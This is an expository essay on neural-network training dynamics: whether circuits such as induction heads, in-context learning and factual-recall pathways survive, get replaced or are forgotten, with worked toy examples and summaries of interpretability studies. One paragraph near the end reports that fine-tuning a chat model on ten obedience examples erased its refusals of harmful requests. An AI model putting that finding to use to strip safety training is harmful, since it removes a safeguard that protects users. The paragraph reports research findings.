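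At each checkpoint, they identified the heads doing each of these jobs and measured how much of the effect passed through them. For example, if disabling every head that feeds the name-mover heads lowers the model's preference for "Mary" by 10 units, and disabling only the S-inhibition heads lowers it by 6, the S-inhibition heads account for 60% of the effect. The measured shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. These shares stayed stable after the circuit formed, even as heads changed roles.

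The algorithm therefore lasted while some of its components did not, much like the "moved" row of the two-unit example. Whether the weights stayed in their first valley depends on how the valley is defined. If the defining relationship requires a particular head to copy names, the weights left the valley when that head stopped doing so. They could have stayed throughout if the relationship requires only that the heads together copy the right name.

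The measurements began only once every type of head had appeared, so they can't detect any cruder algorithm the model used before then. A head can also lose its role because changes in earlier layers alter its input, so a lost role doesn't show that the head's own weights changed. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks, which allow more algorithms, may not show the same stability.

### Induction heads that change roles

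Sometimes a head switches from one role to another. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task that a prompt demonstrates. For example, averaging a function-vector head's output over many prompts that list pairs of opposites, such as "hot, cold" and "tall, short", gives a vector that represents the task "give the opposite".

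To score a head, the researchers shuffled the answers in a prompt so that it no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced the head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They scored induction separately, by measuring how strongly a head attends from a repeated token in a random sequence to the token that followed the earlier copy.

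Across seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many heads that ended with high function-vector scores had begun with induction scores as high as specialised induction heads had. Their induction scores then fell while their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction. This one-way pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because there were hardly any function-vector heads when induction heads were forming.

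The models kept induction in other heads, since the average score of the strongest induction heads only levelled off or fell slightly. But the importance of induction depends on the test. In finished models with more than a billion weights, ablating induction heads with low function-vector scores hurt few-shot accuracy (performance on tasks demonstrated by a few examples in the prompt) about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads hurt it much more. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, induction heads mattered more in most of the larger models.

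Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared, long before the function-vector heads did. Induction may therefore have supported few-shot learning at first and later become unimportant for it. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone, which disappears from a head once the more effective function-vector mechanism has developed there. If so, training reuses the head but erases its old circuit.

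Yin and Steinhardt also consider whether these heads serve as both induction heads and function-vector heads, with attention spreading more widely as the second function develops. The heads' induction scores would then fall even though they still performed induction. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that in GPT-J, some of the heads with the strongest effects show the induction pattern and others do not. Pure function-vector heads are hard to explain if the function-vector mechanism needs induction, and ablating them still does substantial damage. The stepping-stone account doesn't easily explain them either, because some never had high induction scores. Removing induction heads during training would be a more direct test, which Yin and Steinhardt propose for future work.

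### In-context learning that fades

In the Pythia models, few-shot accuracy kept improving until the end of training. *In-context learning*, here meaning the ability to use new information in a prompt without changing the weights, can also disappear. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on sequences of handwritten characters in which every character but the last had a label, and the network had to supply the missing one.

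A network could label a character in two ways. It could copy the label from other drawings of the same character, which the sequence always included. It could also store the labels in its weights, because each character had the same label throughout training. To tell the two strategies apart, the researchers tested the network with the labels 0 and 1, assigned to characters at random in each sequence, so that stored labels wouldn't help.

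The networks first learned to use the context and later lost this ability, while the training loss kept falling. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps, whereas an earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000, before the ability peaked. The ability also faded in deeper networks and in networks trained on token representations from language models instead of on drawings. It faded more slowly when there were more kinds of character to learn.

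The early circuit did not survive, judging by the behavioural test. The training data alone would not have shown this, because both strategies give the right label there. This is the reverse of modular addition, where a general solution replaced memorised answers. Weight decay was important in both cases. Here, penalising large weights seemed to prevent the loss of in-context learning, at least up to a point, which fits the argument by Varma and colleagues that storing many separate answers takes larger weights than applying a rule.

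It is much less certain whether the same thing happens in language models. In these experiments, the network could store the answer to every training question. Ordinary text keeps introducing new names and facts that can be found only in the context, so using the context continues to help a language model predict the text.

### Half of the circuit stays

A network can lose a behaviour but keep some of the components behind it. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the fading in a two-layer transformer small enough to analyse in detail. The model had eight attention heads in each layer and no MLP blocks. It learned 12,800 kinds of character from sequences with two labelled characters and a query.

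The strategy that replaced in-context learning combined memorisation with use of the context. The network had stored each character's label, but it could use this knowledge only when that label appeared somewhere in the context. The following examples show how this hybrid strategy differs from in-context learning. During training, character X always has label 24 and Y always has label 25.

| Test | Context | Query | In-context learning gives | Hybrid strategy gives |
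|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | X 24, Y 25 | X | 24 | 24 |
| New labels | X 0, Y 1 | X | 0 | a guess |
| Swapped labels | X 25, Y 24 | X | 25 | 24 |
| Character missing | Y 24, Z 31 | X | a guess | 24 |

The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences. When the labels were swapped, the network at first followed the context, but eventually it always followed the stored labels.

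In-context learning used the usual induction circuit, with previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second. Under the hybrid strategy, the second-layer heads still found a label and copied it, but the first-layer heads now attended from each position to itself. The researchers suspect that these first-layer heads had learned to turn each label into a representation of its corresponding character, but could not verify this directly.

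They tested the division by combining weights from different checkpoints. For checkpoints after the initial plateau, substituting the final second-layer weights left the network's behaviour almost unchanged, so the second layer had not changed in any way that mattered for the switch. When they fixed the first-layer weights at their values from one checkpoint, the network's behaviour stopped changing from that point on.

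These swaps come closest here to testing the third sense of survival. They show that the later weights could stand in for the earlier ones, not that each weight stayed the same. By that standard, the old circuit's second-layer relationship lasted, but its first-layer relationship lost out to a competing one. The same heads took part in both strategies, so counting the surviving components would not have revealed the change.

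### A later circuit that helps an earlier one

One reason the network learned in-context learning, even though it later dropped it, is that in-context learning and the hybrid strategy share the second layer. Progress towards the hybrid therefore also helps in-context learning.

Singh and colleagues showed this with data that only in-context learning could solve, because labels changed from one sequence to the next. A network trained on this data from scratch got stuck on a long plateau, but one given second-layer weights from the end of the original run learned quickly. The original network's earlier use of in-context learning might have shaped those weights, so the team also tried second-layer weights from a network trained on data that only the hybrid strategy could solve. Weights taken after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences still made in-context learning possible. Earlier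 and later weights did not, presumably because the layer was at first undeveloped and later too specialised.

The order of learning also affected which strategies appeared. When the researchers resumed training on the original data from late checkpoints of the hybrid-only run, in-context learning never emerged. When they resumed from early checkpoints, it emerged and then faded.

The two circuits grow together, unlike in the 2023 account, and the first to finish relies on a part that also belongs to the second. Each circuit helps the other develop, although the finishing order alone would suggest that only the earlier one helps the later.

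### Leaving a shallow valley without crossing a ridge

Singh and colleagues also built a toy model of this exchange. In a reduced version, with single numbers in place of their vectors and every target set to 1, the loss is

$$L = \left[(1 - abc)^2 + 0.1\right](1 - dbc)^2 + 0.1\,a^2d^2$$

The numbers $b$ and $c$ stand for the shared second layer. In-context learning also needs $a$, and the hybrid strategy needs $d$. The last term penalises having both $a$ and $d$, which represents competition for the first layer.

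The loss is about 1.1 when all four numbers are near zero. It is 0.1 when in-context learning is complete ($a = b = c = 1$ and $d = 0$) and 0 when the hybrid strategy is complete ($b = c = d = 1$ and $a = 0$). The hybrid strategy therefore leads to a deeper valley than in-context learning does.

The loss falls along the whole path between them. Suppose in-context learning is complete and $b$ and $c$ stay at 1. At first, gradient flow changes only $d$, which starts to grow. By time 10, $d$ has reached about 0.5 while $a$ is still about 0.9, and the loss has halved. By time 30, $d$ is close to 1 and $a$ has fallen to about 0.3, on its way to zero. As in modular addition, training can replace one circuit with another without crossing a ridge. Here, it builds the new part before it removes the old one.

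In the researchers' version, $a$ is a vector of 20 numbers and $d$ one of 160, so $d$ takes longer to learn and in-context learning comes first. In-context learning doesn't last because the 0.1 inside the square brackets leaves some loss that only the hybrid strategy can remove. Without the 0.1, in-context learning would bring the loss to zero, and there would be no gradient to make $d$ grow.

The model therefore predicts that in-context learning will last if it is faster to learn and reaches an equally low final loss. In the original data, the context contained a different drawing of the query character, which makes matching harder. When the team used the identical drawing instead, in-context learning persisted. It also showed no sign of fading in 12-layer networks with the same change, although fading takes much longer in networks of that size. This successful prediction is good evidence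 for the role of the final loss. The competition term has less support because the model assumes competition without explaining where it comes from.

### A general rule that gives way to particular ones

A similar replacement happens in transformers that learn linear regression, where each prompt contains example pairs generated by a hidden linear rule. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied transformers trained on an intermediate number of rules. The networks first behaved like ridge regression, a standard method that fits a line to the examples while keeping its slope small. Later they specialised in the rules from their training data.

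For example, suppose every rule has the form $y = wx$, and the training data contain only the slopes 1 and 3. A prompt gives one noisy example, $x = 1$ and $y = 2.6$. Ridge regression with a penalty of 0.3 estimates the slope as 2.6/(1 + 0.3) = 2. A specialised network estimates 3, the closer of the two training slopes. The specialised network's estimate is better if the prompt comes from one of the training rules, but ridge regression is right if it comes from a new rule with slope 2.

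Carroll and colleagues explain the change as a shifting trade-off between loss and complexity, and they support this with estimates of the local learning coefficient, λ. On their account, the specialised solution replaces the general one because its lower loss comes to outweigh its greater complexity. The same trade-off favoured the deeper but narrower valley in the free energy example once there were enough data.

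The explanation still assumes, without proof, that results about Bayesian learning carry over to gradient descent. It also treats each solution as a whole. An estimate of λ for the whole network can't show whether the specialised solution reuses components of the general one, as the hybrid strategy did in the character task.

More than two circuits can also emerge in sequence. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) describes circuits that emerge in multiple phases during in-context meta-learning, where a network has to infer its task from the prompt. The later circuits could either replace the earlier ones or extend them, so testing whether the earlier ones survive requires an intervention, such as swapping layers between checkpoints.

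### Circuits across four trillion tokens

All the replacement experiments except Yin and Steinhardt's used small networks and artificial data. The Pythia models learned from real text, but only 300 billion tokens of it. OLMo-2-1B, a language model with about 1.2 billion weights, learned from roughly 4 trillion tokens. Li and Subramani (2026) examined ten of its checkpoints in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* Eight came from the main stage of training and two from separate final anneals, each of which trained the model on about 51 billion tokens of selected data while the learning rate fell.

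Li and Subramani first found a separate circuit for each of 500 inputs per task. Each circuit consisted of the 10% of attention heads and MLP blocks with the highest importance scores, or about 27 of the model's 272 components. They then measured reuse, the average fraction of an input's circuit that also appears in at least 95% of the other inputs' circuits.

Within the first 32 billion tokens, reuse was 44% to 67%, depending on the task. It then declined, mostly between 76 billion and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main stage, it was between 19% and 26% on the John-and-Mary task and lower on the tasks covering addition, logic, science and the colours of objects.

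Reuse compares different inputs at one checkpoint and doesn't compare one checkpoint with another, so this isn't evidence that training discarded most of the early circuits. The two comparisons can give very different results, as in this invented example with two inputs. Letters stand for components, and a component counts as shared if both inputs use it.

| Checkpoint | Circuit for input 1 | Circuit for input 2 | Reuse |
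|---|---|---|---|
| Early | A, B, C | A, B, C | 100% |
| Later, if replaced | D, E, F | D, E, F | 100% |
| Later, if more varied | A, B, C | A, D, E | 33% |

In the second row, none of the early components remain, but reuse is still 100%. In the third row, reuse has fallen to a third even though the first input's circuit hasn't changed. The decline in OLMo-2-1B therefore shows that the circuits for different inputs became less alike, but it doesn't show whether the early components survived.

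High reuse at the start does not show that the model had a working circuit. Its accuracy on addition, science questions and colour questions stayed near chance for most of training. Accuracy rose sharply only during the anneals, from 2% to 37% on addition and from 38% to 98% on colour questions. For these tasks, the importance scores at early checkpoints mostly reflect how the model arrived at wrong answers or guesses.

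### When a circuit stops being necessary

The John-and-Mary task is the clearest case, because the model had a circuit for it from early on. For this task, Li and Subramani used larger circuits, drawn from the top 30% of components, and measured their necessity. This compares the damage from ablating the shared circuit with the damage from ablating a random set of the same size and composition:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{normal accuracy}}$$

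Necessity was 50% to 70% from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main stage. After the anneals it was 9% to 13%.

This looks like the late loss of an established circuit, but other changes could produce the same numbers, such as the random set becoming more important. If normal accuracy is 100%, ablating the circuit leaves 20% and ablating the random set leaves 80%, then necessity is 60%. If ablating the random set later leaves only 30%, necessity falls to 10%, even though ablating the circuit does as much damage as before. This is a real possibility in a model with so few components. On the colour task after the anneals, ablating random sets of the larger size reduced accuracy from 93–98% to 38–63%.

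Li and Subramani also extracted the circuit again at every checkpoint, so the two sets of figures can refer to different components. The low necessity after the anneals might mean that the old circuit had disappeared, that the model had developed backups, or that the method had selected a less important set of components. To distinguish these cases, researchers could ablate the components of the main-stage circuit in the annealed models and report the accuracy with and without the random control. The anneals changed both the data and the learning rate, so this comparison alone would not identify the cause.

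### Two methods, two circuits

Methods for finding circuits disagree, which also complicates any comparison of circuits between checkpoints. Testing each component separately is slow, so researchers usually estimate its importance from gradients. Li and Subramani compared two such methods, EAP-IG and RelP, on five finished models, none of them OLMo-2-1B. EAP-IG multiplies the change in a component's activation between a normal and a corrupted input by an averaged gradient. RelP uses a modified gradient designed to preserve the total importance as it passes back through the layers.

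For the same model and task, the two methods found circuits with an average overlap of 0.23, where overlap is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. At that overlap, two circuits of 30 components each would share about 11. The circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, or about 22 shared components out of 30. Changing the method therefore altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

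Circuits for different tasks overlap heavily, mainly because they contain many of the same MLP blocks. Ablating a task's own EAP-IG circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating other tasks' circuits. Such a circuit can therefore be important to a task without being specific to it. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, but different inputs to the same task then had few neurons in common. With a looser threshold that counted neurons appearing for at least half of the inputs, median reuse was about 4%.

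This affects how to read one part of the Pythia study, in which Tigges and colleagues used EAP-IG to compare the components of circuits at successive checkpoints. They found that circuits in larger models were generally more stable, and that the circuit for choosing a pronoun could change substantially even late in training. MLP blocks that the model needs for any task might raise the overlap between checkpoints, and noise in the extraction might lower it. Overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks would be a useful baseline, since a circuit's overlap with its earlier version would have to be clearly higher than that to show that the specific circuit had persisted.

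Their evidence about the John-and-Mary algorithm is stronger, because they tested what particular heads did and intervened on the connections between them. Singh and colleagues' layer swaps give even stronger evidence about whether circuits survive, because they put weights from one point in training directly into the network from another point. But a swap requires dividing the network in a way that matches its circuits, and that division is much easier to find in a two-layer transformer than in a language model with dozens of layers.

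## New data and limited capacity: when circuits are overwritten

A network leaves a shallow valley for a deeper one because it has too few weights only if the circuit it learns first removes less loss than a later one, and the two circuits need different values for the same weights. The two-mode linear network fails the first condition, because it learns its stronger mode faster and that mode also removes more loss.

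The input a network learns fastest may not be the one that reduces the loss most. For example, a network might have one hidden unit and two independent inputs, each with its own output. The average square of input $i$ is $\lambda_i$, and its correct output is $w_i$ times the input. From small starting weights, the unit's weights for input $i$ grow like $e^{\lambda_i w_i t}$, and learning that input alone reduces the loss by $\tfrac12\lambda_i w_i^2$.

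| Input | $\lambda$ | $w$ | Early growth rate | Loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |

The unit now learns A faster than B, but learning A reduces the loss less. If all the weights start at one millionth, the unit has half learned A by time 3.5, and the loss soon falls from 6.5 to a plateau near 4.5, close to a saddle point. The weights for B keep growing, roughly as $e^{0.85t}$, and displace those for A. At about time 8 the loss is halfway from 4.5 to its final value of 2, where the unit handles only B. Gradient flow crosses no ridge between the saddle and this final state. With a second hidden unit, the network can keep A, add B and reach zero loss.

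A shortage of units can cause overwriting, as Vaintrob and Rimsky suggest, but it isn't the only cause. Modular-addition networks with spare capacity also drop their memorised answers once a more efficient circuit is available. It is harder to say how often real networks meet both conditions.

### Sharing weights

The second condition is stricter than it looks, because two circuits can sometimes share weights without much harm. A layer holds features in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions.

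Suppose a layer can hold only one number $h$ but must pass on two features, each independently equal to 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The network can set $h = x_1 - x_2$, then read the first feature from the positive part of $h$ and the second from the negative part. The readings are right unless both features are active, in which case $h$ is 0 and the squared error is 2, so the average error is $2p^2$. The network can instead use $h$ only for the first feature and always guess $p$ for the second, for an average error of $p(1-p)$.

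| How often each feature is active | Error if they share | Error if one takes all |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.005 | 0.048 |
| 33% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Sharing capacity works better whenever each feature is active less than a third of the time. How much a network can hold therefore depends on how often its circuits are needed at the same time, as well as on its number of weights. Most facts and skills matter for only a small part of ordinary text, so I expect a language model that runs short of capacity to suffer interference between circuits before it loses any of them.

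This calculation compares finished arrangements, so it doesn't show whether training would ever discard a feature the network had already stored. The "shared" arrangement also doesn't fit neatly into the earlier senses of survival. If the layer stored only the first feature and then began to store the second as well, the first could still be recovered correctly whenever the second was absent.

### Gains that cost something elsewhere

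Interference of this general kind occurs in language models. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained models with 14 million to 472 million weights and found that the loss began to fall more slowly, rather abruptly, after about 5,000 to 6,000 steps. They attribute the slowdown to "zero-sum learning", in which an update that improves the prediction of some tokens worsens the prediction of others.

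To measure it, they compare the net change in loss with the total of all the changes, ignoring sign:

$$D = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i \Delta \ell_i\right|}{\sum_i \left|\Delta \ell_i\right|}$$

Here $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change in loss on token $i$. If the loss falls by 1.0 on one token and rises by 0.9 on another, $D$ is about 0.95, because the two changes nearly cancel. During the slowdown, $D$ rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, which by itself cuts net progress tenfold. The average size of a token's change also shrank, from 0.75 to 0.5, which accounts for only a factor of 1.5.

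The slowdown affected larger models less. According to the fitted slopes, doubling the number of training steps after the slowdown lowers the loss by about 0.9% in the smallest model and 2.4% in the 472-million-weight one. Mircea and colleagues suggest that this is because a larger model has more weights on which different tokens' gradients agree. That fits the idea that a shortage of weights makes circuits compete.

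Mircea and colleagues measured losses and gradients on tokens, so their results don't show that any circuit was overwritten. The loss on a token can rise while every circuit stays intact, as it did for "Potter" when induction heads formed in Olsson and colleagues' models. The measured interference is also smaller between checkpoints that are further apart, so some of the damage is temporary.

A more basic problem with reading $D$ as a sign of limited capacity is that the gradients of separate tokens must cancel at any minimum where some loss remains, because their average is zero. In the artificial language of Wen and colleagues, where a model predicts residents' names from their city, raising the probability of one name has to lower the others, however many weights the model has. We should therefore expect some opposition between gradients in any model that has learned most of what it can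 about partly unpredictable text. The difference between small and large models is better evidence for a role of capacity than the high value of $D$ itself, and it supports the view that limited capacity slows progress.

### When the walls disappear

If the training data change, a network can lose a circuit even though it has room to keep it. A circuit's valley exists only because the circuit lowers the loss on some of the training data. Without those data, the loss no longer rises when the weights leave the valley, so training on the next task can move them out of it. Researchers call this loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting.

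The three-weight example from the beginning shows the difference between forgetting and a lack of capacity. Its two old requirements are $w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 1$ and $w_1 = w_2$, and training ended at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). A new task now requires $w_1 = 1$, with loss $(w_1 - 1)^2$.

| Training | Final weights | Loss on old tasks | Loss on new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks only | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0 | 4/9 |
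| Then the new task alone | (1, 1/3, 1/3) | 8/9 | 0 |
| Then old and new together | (1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 |

Three weights are enough to meet all three requirements. Training on the new task alone still breaks the old tasks, because it changes only $w_1$ and the old tasks no longer contribute gradients to the other two weights.

Both old requirements hold all along the straight line from the old solution to the joint one, so the weights stay in the old joint valley. The condition $w_1 = 1$ holds all along the straight line from the joint solution to the solution for the new task alone. But the old loss rises from 0 to 8/9 along the straight line from the old solution to the new-task solution.

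This result is guaranteed in the model because each requirement defines a flat surface. In a real network the surfaces curve, so the result has to be checked by measurement. Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020) did this in *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning*, using two sets of image tasks. In one set, every task used the same handwritten digits, rotated by a different angle. In the other, each task was to tell apart five new classes of photograph. They trained a network on the first task, then continued from those weights in two separate runs, one on the second task alone and one on both tasks together.

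The pattern matched the three-weight example. Starting from the first task's solution, the loss on that task stayed low along the straight line to the joint solution and rose along the line to the solution for the second task alone. The loss on the second task also stayed low along the straight line between its solution and the joint solution. The pattern held as the researchers added more tasks, even with 20 or more in a row.

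I think this is the most direct test of a joint valley in the literature on forgetting. It shows that a network can find a solution to a new task without leaving the low-loss region of the old one, provided that the old data stay in the loss. Pretraining normally keeps sampling from the same mixture of text, so on this evidence we should expect much less forgetting during pretraining than after a change of data. However, the test treats each task as a whole, and low loss along the line doesn't show whether the network uses the same components at both ends.

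Whether the network kept its old ability depended on the direction its weights moved more than on how far they moved. The joint solutions lay farther from the first task's solution than the solutions from sequential training did, but only the joint solutions kept the old ability. In the digit experiment, brief training on the second task alone moved the weights mainly along the steepest directions of the first task's Hessian, up the valley walls. The move to the joint solution avoided those directions.

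Avoiding the steepest directions doesn't always prevent forgetting. When Mirzadeh and colleagues trained for 20 epochs per task instead of 5, both moves avoided those directions, but training on the second task alone still caused forgetting. A valley floor that is level where the weights start can rise further along, and the Hessian at the starting point doesn't capture that rise.

The straight paths can also depend on a shared starting point. When the joint solution started from different random weights, the path crossed a ridge on the photographs but not on the digits. The connection also broke down when the researchers added enough noise to the second task's images, gave enough of them random labels, or left some of the first task's classes out of the joint training. So the joint valley seems easy to reach when tasks have a lot in common, but we know less about tasks that don't.

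Very little old data is enough to restore some of the valley walls. Mirzadeh and colleagues' training method stores one example per class from each old task and penalises any rise in loss along the lines to earlier solutions. After 20 rotated-digit tasks, its average accuracy was 82.3%, compared with 46.3% for plain SGD in sequence and 89.8% for joint training. Limited capacity therefore doesn't explain most of the accuracy that plain SGD lost.

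### Forgetting that a little training reverses

In the experiments above, an old task counts as forgotten when its loss rises. Later work on language models shows that this measure can be badly misleading, at least for facts.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, made up biographies of 200,000 people, with details such as birthday, university and employer. They trained a model on statements about 100,000 of them, then taught it to answer questions about the same people, and finally trained it on questions about 20,000 people it had never seen. Within the first 150 steps of the last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

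To find out whether the facts were gone, they took checkpoints from this last stage, retrained each one briefly on questions about half of the people from the old data, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy was close to 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps and still 96% at the end of the stage. The retraining questions didn't cover the people in the test half, so they couldn't have taught the model where those people were born. The model must have kept those facts but lost the ability to produce them in answer to a question.

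At the start of the last stage, the gradient for the new questions pointed opposite to the gradient for the old ones. The weights therefore moved straight up the wall of the old valley, but this damaged only a small, easily repaired part of the circuitry. Freezing the lowest layers during the new training raised accuracy on the old task from 11% to 44%, while none of the other methods tested without stored data exceeded 22%.

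Zheng and colleagues report something similar for safety training. Training a chat model on ten examples of instructions to be completely obedient lowered its score on a test of refusing harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and training it on ten examples of refusals raised the score back to about 99%. This recovery is weaker evidence that the old circuit survived, because refusing is a single general behaviour. A capable model could perhaps learn to refuse from scratch with ten examples, but it couldn't learn thousands of birthdays from so few.

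In one case, a model partly recovered facts it had forgotten without seeing any old data. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then only on biographies of new people whose answers overlapped with those in B. Recall of A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, then partly recovered, and then slowly declined. When the new answers overlapped with both sets, recall of both declined slowly, without a collapse.

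A simple model of memory explains the difference. Suppose the right answer to an old question in A gets a score of 5 and every other answer gets at most 2. All the new answers lie in B's half of the vocabulary, so training first raises the scores of that whole half. Because the internal representations of all the people have something in common, this also affects questions about A. If the shift adds 4 to every answer in B's half, wrong answers there can reach 6 and beat the right answer. The right answer still leads its own half by at least 3, and if we subtract the shift, it has the highest score again.

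The shift later shrinks because normalisation keeps the internal signal at a fixed length. If a signal has a part of length 1 that is specific to one person and a common shift of length 3, rescaling the whole to length 1 reduces the specific part to $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32. Once the model has learned the new people individually, training on them reduces the common shift to make their specific parts larger, which also makes the old facts accessible again. In versions of the simple model without normalisation, the old facts never came back.

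The slow decline has a different cause. Each new fact also moves the old facts that resemble it, in different directions. These small changes add up, and subtracting a common shift can't repair them. Only the slow decline is overwriting in the sense of the 2023 account, because the collapse hardly changes how the old facts are arranged relative to one another. The collapse is like the "cancelled" row of the two-unit table, where a second unit hides a circuit that still works.

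Palit and colleagues tested the explanation with two interventions. Subtracting the common shift removed the collapse in the small transformer, and removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts in a pretrained language model. Without intervention, the pretrained model recovered its recall only if the names of the new people gave no clue to the answers, so further training can't be relied on to undo the damage.

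All of this concerns stored facts, which researchers can test one by one. For a skill such as continuing a repeated sequence, it is harder to tell whether retraining uncovered a hidden circuit or quickly rebuilt it. A retraining test needs an equivalent of Zheng and colleagues' held-out people, something the model can get right only if the old circuit is still there.

### Do circuits move during further training?

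Other researchers have looked at the circuits themselves as a finished model trains on new text. At first sight their results contradict each other.

In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) trained three language models for ten epochs on newer revisions of about 9,000 Wikipedia articles, of a kind that such models commonly see in pretraining. The style was familiar and only some of the facts were new. At every epoch, they also extracted the circuit that a LLaMA model with a billion weights uses to name a country's head of state. Training replaced most of the original circuit's edges in the first epoch, and the overlap with that circuit kept falling afterwards. They conclude that training keeps rewriting the pathways for factual recall.

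I don't think the evidence shows that training overwrote the original circuit. A second test measured how often each circuit ranked the right answer among its ten likeliest predictions, and the original circuit did best in the last epochs. If training had overwritten it, it should have got worse. A more cautious reading is that the old edges kept working while the extraction method, EAP-IG, began to rank other edges above them. In Li and Subramani's comparison, the circuits EAP-IG found overlapped only slightly with those found by another method.

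The set-up was also narrow, with prompts covering 16 countries in a single sentence pattern. Training changed only two kinds of attention matrix, so the weights of the MLP blocks stayed fixed, and any change in the blocks' importance must have come from changes in their inputs. LLaMA's training data aren't public, so for this model the match between old and new text is an assumption, though a reasonable one.

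The same model's average score on two multiple-choice tests of general skills fell from 50% to 26% over ten epochs, close to the score expected from guessing. When training penalised departures from the original model's predictions, the score stayed at 49%, but the model learned hardly any new facts. Given Zheng and colleagues' results, the obvious next step is to retrain the model briefly on a few questions in the same format. Without that test, we can't tell whether Mousavi and colleagues' model lost the skills or only the habit of answering with a single letter.

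A circuit's work can move to other components (migration), or the same components can do the work differently (revision). A simple overlap score doesn't distinguish the two. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to measure them separately while fine-tuning two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. They measure migration by adding up the absolute change in every edge's causal effect since the start. If three edges have effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and later 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the total change is 1.0. To measure revision, they extract the circuit twice at the same checkpoint, from different samples of the data, and check whether the two versions rank the edges alike. They take poor agreement to mean that the mechanism has not yet settled.

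Circuits migrated in every task examined. In most tasks, attention moved more than the MLP blocks did. It moved about twice as much for continuing repeated sequences (1.65 against 0.84 in the paper's units) and about two and a half times as much for one set of factual questions (1.15 against 0.46). Circuits migrated even on examples that the model had answered perfectly beforehand, so even finished circuits can move. Accuracy on those examples fell by 3 to 7 percentage points.

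One of their experiments bears on competition for weights. They trained a pronoun-choice task alongside different sets of other tasks, and migration in attention rose from 1.44 to 1.67 as the share of components in conflict with the other tasks rose from 6% to 16%. Most of these sets also differed in how many tasks they contained, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The last two sets both had five tasks, and between them migration still rose from 1.56 to 1.67 in attention but fell slightly in the MLP blocks. This weakly suggests that circuits move when they have to share components.

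Migration affected which components were worth training. When Chen and colleagues let training change only the 800 components of the original arithmetic circuit, the model did no better than with 800 components chosen at random. It did much better when they chose components from the circuit found after ordinary fine-tuning. The later circuit evidently used parts that hadn't looked important at the start, but this doesn't show that the earlier parts had stopped working. Some of the measured distance between the circuits may also be noise, since for many tasks two extractions at the same checkpoint agreed only moderately on the attention edges.

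*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) provides the evidence for stability. It examines how models keep track of objects, for instance which of several boxes holds the key. Models fine-tuned on mathematics are much better at this. The paper reports that mainly the same circuit performs the task before and after fine-tuning, and in roughly the same way, by tracking the position of the right object. When the researchers ran the original model's circuit with the fine-tuned weights, it did better than the whole original model. Most of the improvement came from better handling of the position information.

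These findings are easier to reconcile than they look, because the studies measured different things. Re-extracting a circuit at each checkpoint shows which components now matter most, while running the old circuit with the new weights shows whether it still works. After further training, both the object-tracking circuit and Mousavi and colleagues' head-of-state circuit still worked when run with the new weights, even though re-extraction had made the head-of-state circuit seem mostly gone.

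The tasks differ as well. Tracking objects is useful for solving mathematical problems, so the old circuit still lowered the loss on the new data in that study, and moving the weights out of its valley would still have raised the loss. A stricter test would fine-tune on data for which an existing circuit is useless, or for which a different circuit needs the same attention heads. Running the old circuit at each checkpoint and then retraining briefly would show whether it had been hidden, moved or destroyed.
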